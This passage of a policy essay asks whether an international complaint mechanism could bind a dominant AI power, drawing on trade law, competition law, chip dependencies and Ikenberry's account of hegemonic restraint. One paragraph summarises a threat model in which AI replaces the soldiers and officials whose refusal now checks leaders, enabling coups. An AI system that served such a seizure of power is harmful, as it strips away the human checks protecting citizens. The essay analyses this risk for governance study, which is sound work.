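The dominant power's leading developer cuts the price of its AI customer service agents by 90%, which breaks no law. Within two years, call centres in the Philippines lose most of their foreign contracts and hundreds of thousands of people lose their jobs.

The Philippines would struggle to identify a standard that the developer had violated. World Trade Organization rules let countries respond when foreign companies dump goods at unfairly low prices, but no equivalent rules cover services. A competition authority might object if the developer were selling below cost to destroy its competitors, but it would need the developer's accounts to prove this. If AI has simply become cheap to provide, most of the evidence is public, but it wouldn't support a complaint. A competition authority in the hegemon's country would be protecting customers there,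 who are happy with the low price.

The Philippines also has little leverage. It could tax or ban the service at home, but the call centres' clients are abroad. A mechanism that accepted complaints about unfairness, as the UN Guiding Principles allow, could give the workers a hearing. It could not sensibly order the developer to raise its price, which would hurt every customer, including small businesses in poor countries. The Philippines needs a political bargain, such as a share of the taxes on AI profits or money to retrain workers. This may be the largest of the three harms and the one a complaint mechanism is least able to repair.

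### The case that a mechanism would bind

A dominant AI power would still need other countries for a long time. Advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and many of the best researchers at American laboratories come from abroad. The annual report from the Bureau of Industry and Security says that allies' controls on chipmaking equipment do not match American ones and that officials are trying to close the gap. A government that needs this help has a reason to listen to the countries that provide it. China has shown that retaliation works, and these countries could demand a complaint mechanism in return for their cooperation.

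A dominant power's own courts would also help restrain it. If its judges are independent, its officials are already used to obeying them, and it could let foreigners sue by repealing a few exemptions. Moloney argues that the Commerce Department would benefit from giving fuller reasons for its decisions, because judges are more likely to uphold a decision that an agency has explained.

The hegemon may also want other countries' consent. The political scientist John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that leading states have sometimes accepted limits on their power after winning a major war so that weaker states would have less reason to resist them. The United States' long acceptance of World Trade Organization rulings fits this argument. With AI, the hegemon also has a commercial reason to accept limits. A health ministry deciding whether to run its hospitals on a foreign model will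 worry about losing access. A credible right of appeal could persuade it to sign, much as investment treaties were meant to reassure investors.

### The case that it would not

The same reasoning explains why a mechanism might fail. A hegemon will obey a ruling as long as obeying would cost it less than the losses other countries could impose if it refused. Suppose a ruling would cost it US$1 billion. It would obey if other countries could withhold chips and contracts worth US$10 billion. But if, ten years later, it made its own chips and earned most of its money at home, other countries could withhold only US$500 million, and it would ignore the same ruling. Grant and Keohane found that very strong states already escape most outside sanctions. A large lead in AI could make such a state even stronger.

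AI could also weaken restraints within the dominant power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, and that AI systems could replace them. Engineers whose talent gives them some influence today might lose it if AI can do their work too.

Secrecy would make complaints harder to prove than in most of the earlier cases. The town in Paraguay would not know whom to accuse, whereas YMTC at least knew that Commerce had listed it. A tribunal would also take months to examine what AI agents can do in an hour. Late compensation can still be useful, but no ruling can bring back the dead or reverse a permanent loss of military or economic independence.

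The dominant power could also change the rules. Congress exempted the Entity List from ordinary judicial review and could do the same for the Pentagon's list if companies like Xiaomi and WuXi kept winning. The IFC's board narrowed its watchdog's jurisdiction while complaints were pending. Even a mechanism created by treaty may not last. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped hearing cases after the United States blocked appointments to it.

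This second argument is the stronger one if the dominant power no longer needs anyone. The United States today leads in AI but still depends on foreign suppliers and obeys its judges. A complaint mechanism could probably bind a country in that position in cases like the hospital's, and perhaps the town's, but other countries would have to demand it while they can still withhold something that country needs.

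They could also place enforcement outside the hegemon's control, as investors do when they pursue a government's assets abroad. If the hegemon's companies built data centres abroad, the host countries could make permission to operate depend on compliance with the mechanism's rulings. The hegemon could still withdraw, but it would have to leave the buildings and chips behind. This protection would last only as long as the hegemon needed data centres abroad.
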